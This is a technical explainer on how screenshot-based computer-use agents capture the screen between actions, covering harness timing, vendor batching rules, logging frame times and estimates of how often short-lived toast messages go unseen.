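# What computer-use agents do and miss between screenshots, and how to record it

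## How a screenshot-based agent sees the screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the windows, buttons and text fields that a person would use. A model takes in images and text and returns actions, such as a click at a given point or a string to type. A *harness*, which is an ordinary program, executes those actions on a real or virtual machine and sends the results back to the model. Such agents now do well on standard tests. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists four recent models that score between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used set of desktop tasks, compared with 72.4% for people.

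Most agents get still images of the screen, typically one after each action or group of actions, whereas a person watches it continuously. Each image, or *frame*, shows the screen or the browser page at a single instant. Whatever appears and disappears between two frames never reaches the model, and it is often missing from the log of the run too.

### The loop

The harness captures a frame, usually shrinks it, and sends it to the model with the user's instruction and some history of the run. The model computes for a while and returns one or more actions. The harness executes them, pauses to let the software react, and captures the next frame. One turn of this loop is a *step*. Several actions in one step form a *batch*, and the harness may capture nothing between them. The pause after an action is the *settle delay*, and the time between consecutive frames is the *capture interval*.

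Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of the field, write the model's part of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ the current observation, $m_t$ the context retained from earlier steps, and $a_t$ the next action. Nothing else enters the formula. An error message that came and went between two observations can influence the next action only if it left a trace in $o_t$ or $m_t$.

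The settle delay exists because software takes time to respond. Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast harness that returns a frame 2 to 28 milliseconds after an action, compared with two to three seconds for the usual harnesses. They ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on both. In one run with the fast harness, the agent opened a Save As dialog and received a frame captured before the dialog appeared. It requested another frame 5.8 seconds later, which showed the dialog. Over 50 OSWorld tasks, the fast harness cut the machine's own processing from 12.68 to 0.34 seconds per task, but the average task time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds.

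Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* that a short pause catches a half-drawn screen, while a long one gives brief feedback time to vanish before the next frame. Developers have not settled on a length. Su and colleagues found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts alone, and the sample code in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, waits half a second after a click.

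### One step on a clock

Here is a single step with one click. The durations are illustrative but based on measurements. Aggarwal and colleagues timed a click in the OSWorld software at about 0.2 seconds for the action, 2.0 for the fixed pause and 0.3 for the screenshot. The model's 2.5 seconds is calculated from figures in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.6 computed for 26.3 seconds over an average of 10.7 steps per task.

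```
 0.0 s  FRAME 1
   |      harness delivers the image    0.3 s   no capture
 0.3 s
   |      model computes                2.5 s   no capture
 2.8 s
   |      click executes                0.2 s   no capture
 3.0 s
   |      settle delay                  2.0 s   no capture
 5.0 s  FRAME 2
```

(The drawing treats the whole 0.3 seconds as delivery after the instant of capture, which is a simplification.)

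The harness has images of the screen at 0.0 and 5.0 seconds, and none in between. Before the agent clicks at 2.8 seconds, any change on the screen comes from the software itself or is a late effect of the previous action. The model is meanwhile computing from an image that may already be out of date. Su and colleagues call an action *stale* if it was valid on the frame the model received but a change on the screen had made it invalid by the time it was executed. After 2.8 seconds, the changes also include the software's response to the click. The settle delay covers only the first part of that response. If the software takes three seconds to respond, the result appears after frame 2, while the model is already computing the next action.

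Actual step times vary considerably. Li and Shi put the capture interval at 3 to 5 seconds. That fits *UI-Mate* (2026), an open-weight agent whose median step in one profiled run took 3.03 seconds, including 2.11 seconds for the model call. The estimate looks too low for some current agents. GPT-6 Astra on the ordinary harness averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 steps per task, or about 15 seconds per step, of which the machine's own processing took only about two. On a phone, *PastForward* (2026) measured the model's share of step time at 77%.

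For many agents, most of the gap between screenshots is the time the model spends computing, so tuning the settle delay will do little to shorten it. In the *UI-Mate* run, halving the time spent on everything outside the model call would have shortened the median step by only about 15%. Sending the model several past frames does not fill the gap either because, as Li and Shi note, those frames come from the ends of earlier steps and not from the moments between them.

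A *transient state* is anything the interface shows or holds for a limited time and then removes or replaces. Examples include a progress spinner, a page that redirects the browser, and a value in a form field that a script later clears. A *toast* is a small message, such as "Saved" or "No network found", that appears over an interface and closes by itself after a few seconds. Most dialogs stay open until someone answers them, so they usually appear in the next frame, but some close on a timer. Li and Shi also count moving video as lost, along with all sound, since the standard loop has no audio channel.

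### Screen, model input and session record

When people discuss a run, "what the agent saw" can mean any of three things. The *screen* is what the display showed continuously, whether or not anyone captured it. The *model input* is what the harness sent to the model in a particular step. The *session record* is everything that someone stored about the run for later review. The session record can differ from the model input, and the input is not necessarily a fair sample of the screen.

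A frame can lack something that was on the screen when it was captured. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) describes drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the browser's page area. A harness that captures only the page misses these menus, however long they stay open. Shrinking the image also loses detail. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840-pixel display is about 5 pixels wide after the harness scales the frame down to 1280 by 720. A record that keeps the full-size original will therefore show a legible tick mark that the model may have been unable to make out.

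The model's input also changes from step to step because harnesses drop old screenshots. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models measure text and images, and a context window of 200,000 tokens fills up in well under 100 screenshots. Anthropic's May 2026 guidance suggests replacing older screenshots with the text placeholder "[Image omitted]". Its suggested settings keep the three most recent screenshots and remove 25 at a time. Removing them in batches saves money, because removing one every turn would change the earlier part of the prompt each time and lose the discount for repeating an unchanged prompt.

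If each step adds one screenshot, the model receives all of them up to the 28th. The 29th triggers the first pruning, which replaces 25 images with placeholders and leaves four. The count then climbs back to 28 before the next pruning. A screenshot from ten steps ago may therefore be in the model's input or missing from it, depending on where the run is in this cycle, and a reviewer has to count screenshots to find out. Which images are removed also depends on the implementation. Anthropic's sample code keeps the first screenshot of the run, although the written rule beside it would drop the oldest images first.

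After a screenshot is pruned, the model has only text about what it showed, which may be a remark it happened to make at the time or a deliberate note. Li and Shi have the model write a short description of whatever is visually new in each step. These descriptions stay in the history after the images are removed, including any misread numbers. For long runs, Anthropic recommends *compaction*, in which a model-written summary replaces the conversation and only a few recent screenshots are kept alongside it. Its current documentation advises using compaction instead of pruning by the harness on its newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Compaction also removes old images from the model's context, so the model's input still differs from the record.

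In all these cases, the record can still hold frames that the model no longer has. The record can also easily lack images that the model received. Anthropic's sample pruning function replaces images with placeholders in the same list that holds the conversation, so a developer who saves that list at the end of the run, thinking it is the full transcript, saves placeholders instead of the pruned images. A harness may also send the model an enlarged view of part of the screen but log only the full-size frames. Anthropic's documentation leaves the storage of screenshots to the developer, so a frame that the harness never saved is probably lost permanently.

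*UI-Mate* avoids most of this by adding the screenshots, model inputs and actions to a file as the run proceeds. A reviewer can then check both what the harness captured and what the model received at a given step. Without the model inputs, a more detailed record can mislead the reviewer. For example, a separate recording of the whole screen may show an error message, and the reviewer could conclude that the agent ignored it when no frame containing it reached the model.

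### An error message that closes too soon

Suppose an agent has to correct a customer's delivery address in a web application. It types the new address and clicks Save, finishing the click at 3.0 seconds on the clock above. The server is slow, so frame 2, at 5.0 seconds, shows the form with the new address and no error. At 5.2 seconds a toast appears that reads "Address not saved: postcode missing". The model is still computing from frame 2, and at 7.8 seconds it returns a click on the next customer in the list. The toast closes at 9.2 seconds, and frame 3, at 10.0 seconds, shows the next customer's page. The agent finishes its list and reports every address as corrected.

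The agent has decided without a fact it needed. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result, and suggests prompting it to evaluate a screenshot after each step. That advice is sensible, but it would not have been enough here because frame 2, the screenshot after the step, showed nothing wrong. Reopening the first customer's page would have revealed the failure, but checking this way would add a step to every save.

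When the parcel goes to the old address, the reviewer has a record of three screenshots and two clicks, all consistent with a successful save. The reviewer cannot tell whether the application showed an error between screenshots, failed without showing one, or saved the address and later lost it. A missed error would point to a problem with the harness and its timing, while the other two possibilities would point to a problem with the application. The agent's own report doesn't help, because it is based on the same screenshots.

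To get further, the reviewer would have to know when the harness took frames 2 and 3, which an action log may not show. It would also help to know how often a four-second message falls entirely between frames five seconds apart, and which kinds of message close that quickly. The agent's builder would want to know whether an extra frame at 7 seconds would have been worth taking, or whether the page could have notified the harness when the message appeared. The builder would also want to know how strongly the absence of an error message from a run's record suggests that none appeared.

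## Finding out when the frames were taken

The reviewer of the delivery-address run could not get further without knowing when frames 2 and 3 were taken. Model developers publish rules for how a harness should return results, and these rules limit when in a step a frame can be taken. The harness's code sets how long it waits before capturing the frame. Finding the actual times in a particular run requires a log with timestamps, but the log is easy to misread without knowing both the rules and the wait.

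### What the vendors ask for

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's current tool, whose version name carries the date August 1, 2026, gives Claude 17 actions and lets it return several in one turn. The harness runs them in order and sends back a result for each. Only `screenshot` and `zoom` need an image in the result. For a click or typing, Anthropic accepts a short text such as "OK", so a frame normally exists because the model requested one. Claude typically ends a batch with a screenshot, and when it doesn't, the harness can attach one to the last result. Developers can also request a closing screenshot in the system prompt, but none of this is required. A `zoom` image covers only one region of the screen, so it would not show a toast in the opposite corner.

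When one action in a batch fails, the harness must skip all the later ones. The screenshot usually comes last, so it is usually skipped, as it is in Anthropic's example. The model then gets a text description of the failure instead of a new image, so the next frame arrives at least one model call later than usual.

Developers whose harness can run only one action per round trip can set `disable_parallel_tool_use`, which limits the model to one action per turn. This doesn't guarantee a frame for every action, because a screenshot is itself an action. If the harness returns only "OK" after a click, the model needs another turn to take a screenshot.

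OpenAI offers two routes. With its computer tool, the model returns an ordered list of actions, and the harness executes them all and then sends back one screenshot. The model can include a `screenshot` action in the list, but that does not guarantee a frame at that point. OpenAI's sample desktop code, for example, skips the `screenshot` action and captures the screen only after the whole list has run. A log entry of "click, screenshot, click" is therefore not evidence that the harness captured anything between the clicks.

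For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends the other route, code execution. The model writes a short Python or JavaScript program, which may contain loops and conditions, and the harness runs it. The model receives an image only when the program calls a function named `display`. In its sample instructions, OpenAI asks the model to check the screen "after a short group of actions", but the program can return any number of images, including none. A loop that clicks "Next" until the button disappears may click three times or thirty, and the number can't be determined from the program's text alone. The program can also capture the screen, inspect the image in code and never display it. The sample instructions call for keeping screenshots in memory, so such an image probably leaves no file.

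The sample client stops waiting for a program after 30 seconds. OpenAI warns that this limits only how long the client waits, so the program may keep clicking after that unless the execution service has its own limit.

Google's sample code for the Gemini API executes a whole batch of actions, then takes a single screenshot and copies it into every result. A batch of four actions therefore puts four copies of the same image into the conversation. Each result holds an image and the page's address, which suggests a separate frame for each action. Google's rules also appear to provide the most frames, because Google tells developers to capture a new screenshot after an action and to return a separate result for every function call.

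The sample in Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, the corresponding page for Google Cloud customers, is easier to misread. It takes a separate screenshot for each action, under the comment "Take screenshot after each action", but it takes them all after the whole batch has run and the program has paused for a second. The images may differ slightly if something on the page is moving, but none of them shows the screen as it was after the first click.

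### Why one frame per action no longer holds

These agents generally used to look at the screen after each action. In May 2026, Anthropic still listed batch tools among its experimental settings. The tool released in August made batches standard, and Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes this as several actions per turn "instead of one per model call". The incentive is speed. One customer quoted in the announcement cut its longest insurance-claims workflow from 32 minutes to 13.

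With the timings from the previous section, four clicks made one per step take 20 seconds and give four frames. If the model puts all four in one batch, with a single pause at the end, they take about 5.6 seconds (0.3 for delivery, 2.5 for the model, 0.8 for the clicks and 2.0 for the pause) and give one frame. This assumes that planning four clicks takes the model no longer than planning one. The capture interval barely changes, from 5 to 5.6 seconds, but one frame is now the only record of four actions, and it misses any intermediate screen that a later click replaced.

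Batch size also depends on the work. Anthropic recommends batches for self-contained actions, such as filling in several fields of a form, and advises against them for exploring an unfamiliar site or recovering from an error. A figure for actions per frame from one kind of task may therefore not apply to another. Anthropic also suggests that a harness remind the model about batching when the model keeps sending single actions, so the figure can rise partway through a run.

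What counts as one action also varies. A single `type` action in Google's sample can click a field, select its contents, delete them, type the new text and press Enter. Anthropic's `key` action can repeat a keystroke up to 100 times. So two logs with the same number of actions per frame may differ a good deal in how much the agent did to the interface.

You still get one frame per action if the model happens to return one action at a time and the harness attaches a screenshot to each result. Many older harnesses work this way. The tool's version name in the API request is a good place to start checking whether a run did.

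### Pauses in the harness code

The vendors let developers choose the settle delay, and their samples differ in how long it is and where it goes. A third-party copy on the website Glama of what appears to be Anthropic's 2024 reference tool sets a screenshot delay of 2.0 seconds, four times the pause in Anthropic's current sample.

| Code | Pause | When the frame is taken |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Anthropic's 2024 tool (Glama) | 2.0 s before a screenshot | after the pause |
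| Anthropic, current sample | 0.5 s after a click | when the model asks, or when the harness adds one |
| OpenAI, current desktop handler | none after a click; 2 s for a `wait` action | once, after the batch |
| Google, Gemini API sample | page load (up to 5 s) plus 1 s, after every action | once, after the batch |
| Google, Google Cloud sample | 1 s, after the batch | once per action, all after the pause |

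The position of the pause matters as much as its length. Over a batch of four actions, Google's Gemini API sample pauses for a total of at least four seconds, while its Google Cloud sample pauses for only one. Neither sample captures anything until the batch ends. With OpenAI's handler, any delay to let the screen settle would have to be in the code that calls it.

The Python and JavaScript versions of the Gemini sample also handle slow pages differently. Both wait up to five seconds for a page to load. If it still hasn't loaded, the JavaScript version waits one more second and carries on. The Python version treats the timeout as an error, skips the extra second and reports the action to the model as failed, even if the click went through. A reviewer who finds an "error" beside a click in a log from the Python version should check whether the page changed anyway.

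In the desktop benchmark OSWorld, each call to `env.step` executes an action and returns one observation, as shown in a copy of its quickstart program on Hugging Face. According to the *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, the observation can be a screenshot, an accessibility tree (a text description of the controls on the screen) or both. The settle delay differs between OSWorld's official agent scripts, so the reviewer has to find the script used for the run.

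Two other pauses do not appear in the harness's settings. The model can choose to wait. Anthropic's `wait` and `hold_key` actions can each last up to 300 seconds, so two frames can be five minutes apart. A person may also have to approve an action. Anthropic advises developers to ask for confirmation before each action runs, not just before the batch, so an agent can stop halfway through a batch until someone responds. In its sample instructions, Google reminds the model to get the latest screen after the user has confirmed.

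### Intervals that researchers have measured

The June 2026 paper by Li and Shi contains enough data to check their estimate of 3 to 5 seconds. For several agents in the ordinary screenshot loop, they report the average number of steps and the average duration of a task, which together give the time per step:

| Model | Steps per task | Seconds per task | Seconds per step | Of which outside the model call |
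|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 13.4 | 35.1 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.0 | 26.6 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.7 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5 | 55.3 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 9.3 | 117.0 | 12.6 | 1.9 |

Only two of the five models fall between 3 and 5 seconds. A sixth, Grok-4, took 80 to 180 seconds for a single call. The published range is therefore a reasonable first guess for a fast model on browser tasks, but measuring is much more reliable.

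Li and Shi list a wait of 2.0 seconds after each action among their settings, but the last column shows that the time outside the model call averaged less than two seconds per step for all five models. So the harness can't have paused for two seconds in every step. Skipping the pause after the final step would explain the average for EvoCUA-32B but not for the other four. Perhaps the harness skips the pause after some actions, or the setting applies only to some configurations. A delay in a list of settings is therefore not evidence that the harness waited that long in a given step.

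Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, reports a longer time between screenshot and action. Xu's program logged when it captured the screenshot and when it sent the mouse or keyboard input to the operating system. In ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu virtual machine, the mean was 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds and a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

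This is the time from observation to action, so it isn't directly comparable with Li and Shi's figure. It stops when the click begins, which leaves out the click itself, the settle delay and everything else before the next capture. On the clock in the previous section, the time from observation to action is 2.8 seconds and the capture interval is 5.0, with the click and the pause taking the other 2.2. If they took as long in Xu's harness, its frames were nearly nine seconds apart. The observation-to-action time measures how old the model's image was when it clicked, but the reviewer needs the interval between frames to judge what might have appeared and disappeared unseen.

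The intervals between screenshots also change during a run. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) broke down the time that several agents spent on OSWorld tasks and found that model calls for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of it, and that these calls became slower as a task went on. Some of the agents made separate calls for planning, locating a control on the screen and reviewing the result, so one step could contain several model calls. Timing only the first ten steps of a long run will probably underestimate the later intervals. Dropping old screenshots from the model's input may limit this slowdown, which is another reason to time whole runs.

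### Working from a log without frame times

Many existing logs lack the times a reviewer wants. Anthropic's sample logging function records each action's type, parameters and result but not its time, and Python's standard logging module adds a time only if the developer includes it in the format. Anthropic does suggest storing a timestamp with each screenshot. Google advises developers to log both the actions the model suggested and those the harness executed. The two can differ when the model suggests a batch of actions, because any that follow a failure or a refused confirmation may never run.

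The times of the API calls usually survive somewhere, and they put limits on the interval. Suppose the harness takes one frame per step, after the model's response and before the next request. Let $q_k$ be the time it sent request $k$, which carried frame $k$, and $r_k$ the time it received the response. Frame $k$ then dates from between $r_{k-1}$ and $q_k$, and if $f_k$ is the exact time of its capture,

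$$r_k - q_k \;\le\; f_{k+1} - f_k \;\le\; q_{k+1} - r_{k-1}.$$

The interval between two frames is at least as long as the model call and at most as long as the time from the previous response to the next request. For frames 2 and 3 on the earlier clock, the limits are 2.5 and 7.5 seconds, and the true value is 5.0. If the reviewer can confirm that the harness always pauses for two seconds before capturing, the limits narrow to 4.5 and 5.5 seconds, which is often precise enough. The formula fails when a step returned no frame or a program captured several.

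The modification time of a saved image can help too, although it shows when the image was saved, not when it was captured. If a harness writes all its screenshots to disk at the end of the run, those times are useless.

### Logging the times and reading them

For new runs, the fix takes a few lines of code. This function adds one timed entry to a file:

```python
import json, time

def note(event, step, **details):
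    entry = {"t": time.monotonic(), "event": event, "step": step, **details}
    with open("times.jsonl", "a") as f:
        f.write(json.dumps(entry) + "\n")
```

`time.monotonic` is a clock that never jumps when the computer corrects its date and time, so it is safe for measuring intervals. It has no fixed starting point, so the harness should also write the ordinary date and time once, at the start of the run, for comparison with server logs. The procedure is then:

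1. Call the function at every capture, with the name of the image file and a note of whether the harness sent that image to the model.
2. Call it at the start and end of every action, including each action inside a batch. If the harness skips an action, log that as well.
3. After the run, list the capture times in order and subtract each from the next. Count captures and not images, since one capture may appear in several results.
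4. Report the median interval, the longest interval and the number of actions per frame, with the largest number that fell between two frames.

When the model writes programs, the logging calls belong inside the functions those programs use to click, type and capture the screen. Otherwise the log shows when a program started and finished, but none of the clicks in between. If the desktop runs on another machine, the harness should log when it requests a screenshot and when the screenshot arrives, because the capture happened somewhere between those two times.

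Here is an invented log from an agent that corrects addresses. Each line gives the start and end times of one action, in seconds. The harness pauses for two seconds before the screenshot that ends a batch.

```
step   event                     start     end
  -    frame 1                     0.0
  1    click "Edit"                3.1     3.3
  1    frame 2                     5.3
  2    click postcode field        8.1     8.3
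  2    type postcode               8.3     8.9
  2    click "Save"                8.9     9.1
  2    frame 3                    11.1
  3    click "Next customer"      14.4    14.6
  3    type street name           14.6    14.8   failed
  3    screenshot                                skipped
  4    frame 4                    21.3
  5    click street field         24.0    24.2
  5    frame 5                    26.2
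  6    click "Save"               29.3    29.5
  6    frame 6                    31.5
```

The five intervals between the six frames were 5.3, 5.8, 10.2, 4.9 and 5.3 seconds, with a median of 5.3 seconds. The agent attempted eight actions, an average of 1.6 for each frame after the first. The most it attempted between consecutive frames was three, in step 2.

The long interval comes from step 3. Typing failed, so the harness skipped the screenshot at the end of the batch, and the model needed another call before it requested a screenshot. The click on "Next customer" had already gone through at 14.6 seconds, but the first frame of the new page was taken at 21.3 seconds. Nearly a third of the run passed between frames 3 and 4. The average time per step would hide this, because 31.5 seconds over six steps is 5.25 seconds per step, almost the same as the median interval.

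Xu's measure, the time from the latest frame to the start of the action, averages 3.1 seconds over the eight actions in the same run, about half the mean capture interval of 6.3 seconds. Someone who mistook it for the gap between frames would badly underestimate how long the screen went unrecorded. The run's report could include this line: "six frames; median interval 5.3 s, longest 10.2 s (screenshot skipped after an error); 1.6 actions per frame, at most 3".

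## Estimating how many short-lived events are missed

Frame times let a reviewer estimate how many short-lived events fell between frames. If frames are five seconds apart, a four-second message unrelated to the agent's actions falls entirely between two frames one time in five. In the delivery-address example, the agent's own click led to the message, so the estimate must also account for a few delays. Depending on those delays, such a message may be missed every time or never.

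### Messages unrelated to the agent's timing

Take a notice of new email, which can arrive at any moment. The harness captures a frame every $T$ seconds, and the notice stays on the screen for $d$ seconds. Suppose it appears $u$ seconds after the latest frame. The next frame comes at $T$ and the notice closes at $u + d$, so the frame shows the notice if $u + d \ge T$. In other words, the notice has to appear in the last $d$ seconds of the interval. Since it is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, the chance of capture is the length of that last stretch divided by the length of the whole:

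$$P(\text{captured}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

The 1 is there because a notice that lasts at least as long as the interval cannot fit between two frames.

If an agent takes a screenshot every 5 seconds, a message that stays up for 2 seconds has a 40% chance of being captured. A 4-second message has about a 62% chance when the interval is 6.5 seconds, but a 27% chance when it is 15 seconds, which is the average time GPT-6 Astra took per step on the ordinary harness.

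The more messages appear during a run, the more likely the harness is to miss at least one. If five messages appear independently of each other and the frames have a 62% chance of showing each one, the chance that they show all five is $0.62^5$, or about 9%. The harness therefore misses at least one message about 91% of the time, and on average it misses 1.9 of the five.

The 91% chance of missing at least one message assumes that the messages are independent, but the average of 1.9 missed messages holds either way. If all five appeared and closed together, any frame would show either all of them or none, and the chance of missing any would fall to 38%.

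### Irregular intervals

Real intervals vary, often a lot. Let the intervals in a run be $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$. Each one ends with a stretch in which a new message will still be up when the next frame comes. That stretch is $d$ seconds long, or the whole interval if the interval is shorter than $d$. Adding up the stretches and dividing by the total time gives the chance of capture:

$$P(\text{captured}) = \frac{\sum_i \min(T_i, d)}{\sum_i T_i} = \frac{E[\min(T, d)]}{E[T]}$$

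Here $E$ means the average over the intervals. (Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $n$ gives the second.)

Suppose half the intervals between screenshots last 3 seconds and half last 10, and the message lasts 4 seconds. The average of $\min(T, d)$ is $(3 + 4)/2 = 3.5$ seconds and the average interval is 6.5 seconds, so the chance that a screenshot captures the message is about 54%. Constant intervals of 6.5 seconds gave 62%.

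An example with two intervals shows where the difference comes from. If both last 6.5 seconds, each has 4 good seconds at the end, for a total of 8 out of 13. If the first lasts 3 seconds and the second lasts 10, all 3 seconds of the first are good, but the second still has only 4 good seconds, so the total falls to 7 out of 13.

In general, $\min(T, d)$ rises with $T$ up to $d$ and is flat after that. For a function of this concave shape, Jensen's inequality gives

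$$E[\min(T, d)] \le \min(E[T], d),$$

so irregular intervals can never do better than constant ones with the same mean. They do equally well if all the intervals are at least as long as the message, or all at most as long. A 2-second toast has a 31% chance against the mix of 3 and 10 seconds, the same as against a steady 6.5. Irregularity hurts when some intervals are shorter than the message and others longer.

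The average chance of catching a message has to be weighted by interval length, because longer intervals contain more of the messages. Here, the 10-second intervals take up 10 of every 13 seconds, so they contain 10 of every 13 messages. An unweighted average of 100% for the 3-second intervals and 40% for the 10-second ones gives 70%, which is too high.

With a list of capture times, the calculation takes three lines of code:

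```python
def capture_chance(times, d):
    gaps = [b - a for a, b in zip(times, times[1:])]
    return sum(min(g, d) for g in gaps) / sum(gaps)
```

For the six-frame log in the previous section, this function returns a 63% chance of capturing a 4-second message. Dividing 4 by the median interval of 5.3 seconds would give 75%, because the median doesn't reflect the length of the 10.2-second gap after the failed action. If only a summary of a run is available, the mean interval is a better choice than the median, but it still gives an upper limit on the chance of capture.

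### Messages that the agent's own action causes

Many toasts are responses to a click. Here the message appears a certain time after the action, and so does the frame, so chance may play no part at all. If a toast appears $a$ seconds after the click and the harness captures a frame $f$ seconds after the click, the frame shows the toast exactly when

$$a \le f \le a + d.$$

Suppose a 4-second toast appears 0.3 seconds after a click. It stays on the screen until 4.3 seconds after the click, so a frame taken at 1 second always shows it.

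Now suppose the same click is the first of six one-second actions in a batch, and the harness captures a single frame at the end. The click finishes at 1.0 seconds, the toast is visible from 1.3 to 5.3 seconds, and the harness captures the frame at 6.0 seconds, so it misses the toast every time. The formula for unrelated messages would have given 67%, which is badly wrong in both examples. Running the task again with the same timing won't help, because the new record will have the same gap.

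If all six actions produced such a toast, and the toasts didn't interfere with each other, the frame at 6.0 seconds would show the toasts from the second through fifth actions. The sixth would not have appeared yet. A two-second settle delay would move the frame to 8.0 seconds, when the sixth toast would be visible along with the fourth and fifth, but the second and third would be gone.

An agent's actions often cut a message short. According to *Snackbars*, a page in Google's Material Design documentation, Android dismisses the current snackbar (a toast at the bottom of the screen) before it shows a new one. A snackbar can also close when the user touches something else on the screen. An agent that saves six records in quick succession can therefore remove each confirmation with its next click. In that case $d$ is the time until the next action, regardless of the duration the developer set.

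When the delay $a$ varies, whether a frame captures the message again depends partly on chance. The delivery-address agent had frames 2 and 7 seconds after its click on Save. Both frames miss a 4-second error toast only if the server takes between 2 and 3 seconds to respond, as it did in the example (2.2 seconds), assuming that the agent's next click doesn't remove the toast. If the server's response times were spread evenly over many seconds, the harness would miss about one error in five, the same rate as for messages unrelated to the agent's actions. If the server nearly always took about 2.5 seconds, the harness would miss nearly all of them. The delay is worth measuring for any action whose outcome matters.

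### How long messages stay on the screen

The remaining number is $d$. For Android toasts, the official reference, Android Developers' *Toast*, lists a "short" and a "long" duration but doesn't give either in seconds. Capacitor, a toolkit for building phone apps with web code, gives 2 seconds for a short toast and 3.5 for a long one. Android's source code is consistent with those figures. A file from the Android Open Source Project (2020) sets a backstop that closes a toast's window after 4 or 7 seconds, and an earlier change to the code, Carr's *Fix swapped toast timeouts*, set the backstop to twice the display time.

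Material Design shows snackbars for 4 to 10 seconds. Its web component defaults to 5 seconds and throws an error for any timeout outside that range except -1, which turns the timer off. SAP's design guidelines for Android give the same range. Material UI, a React library, lets the developer choose the time, and the example in a Mintlify-hosted copy of its documentation uses 6 seconds. A post in *UI toasts, notifications and conforming to time limits (2.2.1)*, a thread on WebAIM's accessibility mailing list, gives 3 to 10 seconds as the typical range for design systems, including those of Salesforce and IBM.

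The table gives the chance of capturing a message that appears at a time unrelated to the agent's timing, assuming constant intervals. The first column of percentages corresponds to the three samples per second that Li and Shi take between steps.

| Message | Duration | Every 0.33 s | Every 1 s | Every 5 s | Every 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android toast, short | 2 s | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
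| Android toast, long | 3.5 s | 100% | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Material snackbar, minimum | 4 s | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Material web snackbar, default | 5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Material UI snackbar, documentation example | 6 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Material snackbar, maximum | 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One frame per second would be enough to capture everything in the table, so faster sampling matters only for briefer events. By the formula, the chance of capturing an event shrinks gradually as the event gets shorter. At Li and Shi's sampling rate, a 0.2-second flash still has a 60% chance of appearing in a sample, although they treat events shorter than about 300 milliseconds as too brief to capture.

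Some of the 100% entries depend on exact timing. A 5-second snackbar is certain to appear in a frame if the interval is exactly 5 seconds, but its chance in the six-frame log is 79%. Messages also fade in and out, so they are readable for slightly less than their nominal duration.

The table has no row for desktop notification banners because how long they stay up depends on the operating system and its settings. Triggering a banner on the agent's own machine and timing it gives a better value than any general figure.

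Android settings can also change the durations. Jao's *Update toast to use a11y api for duration timeout* made toasts follow the user's accessibility timeout. Google's *Change time to take action* lists the choices on Android 10 and later as the default, 10 seconds, 30 seconds, 1 minute and 2 minutes, and warns that not all apps support the setting. A builder who chooses 30 seconds on a test phone can capture most toasts from apps that support it, without changing the harness. It makes sense to note the setting in the session record, because the same agent would miss more toasts on an ordinary phone.

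Whether a message has a button can matter too. The app-building toolkit Flutter now keeps a snackbar with an action button on the screen until the user responds, unless the developer chooses otherwise (Flutter, *SnackBar with action no longer auto-dismisses*). Snackbars without a button still close on a timer. So in a recent Flutter app, "Message deleted" with an Undo button will probably be in the next frame, while a plain "Message deleted" may not be.

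### Accessibility rules on time limits

Self-closing messages are also a problem for people who read slowly or use a screen reader. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) covers time limits in criterion 2.2.1 of its Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), part of Level A, the most basic level of conformance. W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)* gives three ways to comply. A website can let users turn the limit off in advance, or let them adjust it in advance to at least ten times the default. Alternatively, it can warn them before time runs out, give them at least 20 seconds to extend the limit with a simple action such as pressing the space bar, and allow at least ten extensions. The criterion exempts limits that are part of real-time events such as auctions, essential to the activity, or longer than 20 hours.

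Toasts are allowed under this rule mainly because W3C doesn't count every disappearing message as a time limit. In its example, an email program announces new mail in a toast for 5 seconds, and users can still find the mail in the inbox after the toast closes. The criterion would apply if the toast were the only way to find out. The delivery-address error is a borderline case because a user who reopens the customer's page can see that the save failed but perhaps not why.

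Accessibility specialists disagree about how far the exemption goes. Vispero, an accessibility company, argues that messages which vanish too quickly fail the criterion unless users can change the settings to keep them on screen longer, and the WebAIM post makes a similar argument. In a June 2025 W3C mailing-list discussion, quoted in a message by Livesey, one participant wanted a toast to disappear only after everybody had had time to read it. Another replied that toasts which disappear automatically violate the rule.

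An application can also comply and still show the agent a 5-second toast, for example if it offers a longer display time in its settings but nobody has selected it for the agent's account. The criterion covers only time limits set by the content itself, not those set by the browser or, presumably, by the operating system for its banners.

The 20-second warning may be the most useful part for agents. If a website follows the rule, its warning that a session is about to expire stays up long enough to appear in at least one frame at any capture interval up to 20 seconds. Where a developer has relied on the exemption for toasts, the same information should be elsewhere in the application, so an agent that missed the toast can look for it there.

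### From capture to use, and the missing rate

The chance of capturing a message is an upper limit on the chance that the model uses it. Another window may cover the message, the harness may shrink the frame until the text is illegible, or the model may fail to use text that is legible. When Li and Shi gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 extra frames from between its steps, with the prompt format unchanged, its score rose from 57 to 58 out of 100 tasks. About 40 of those tasks involved sound, which frames can't capture, but the gain on the rest was still tiny.

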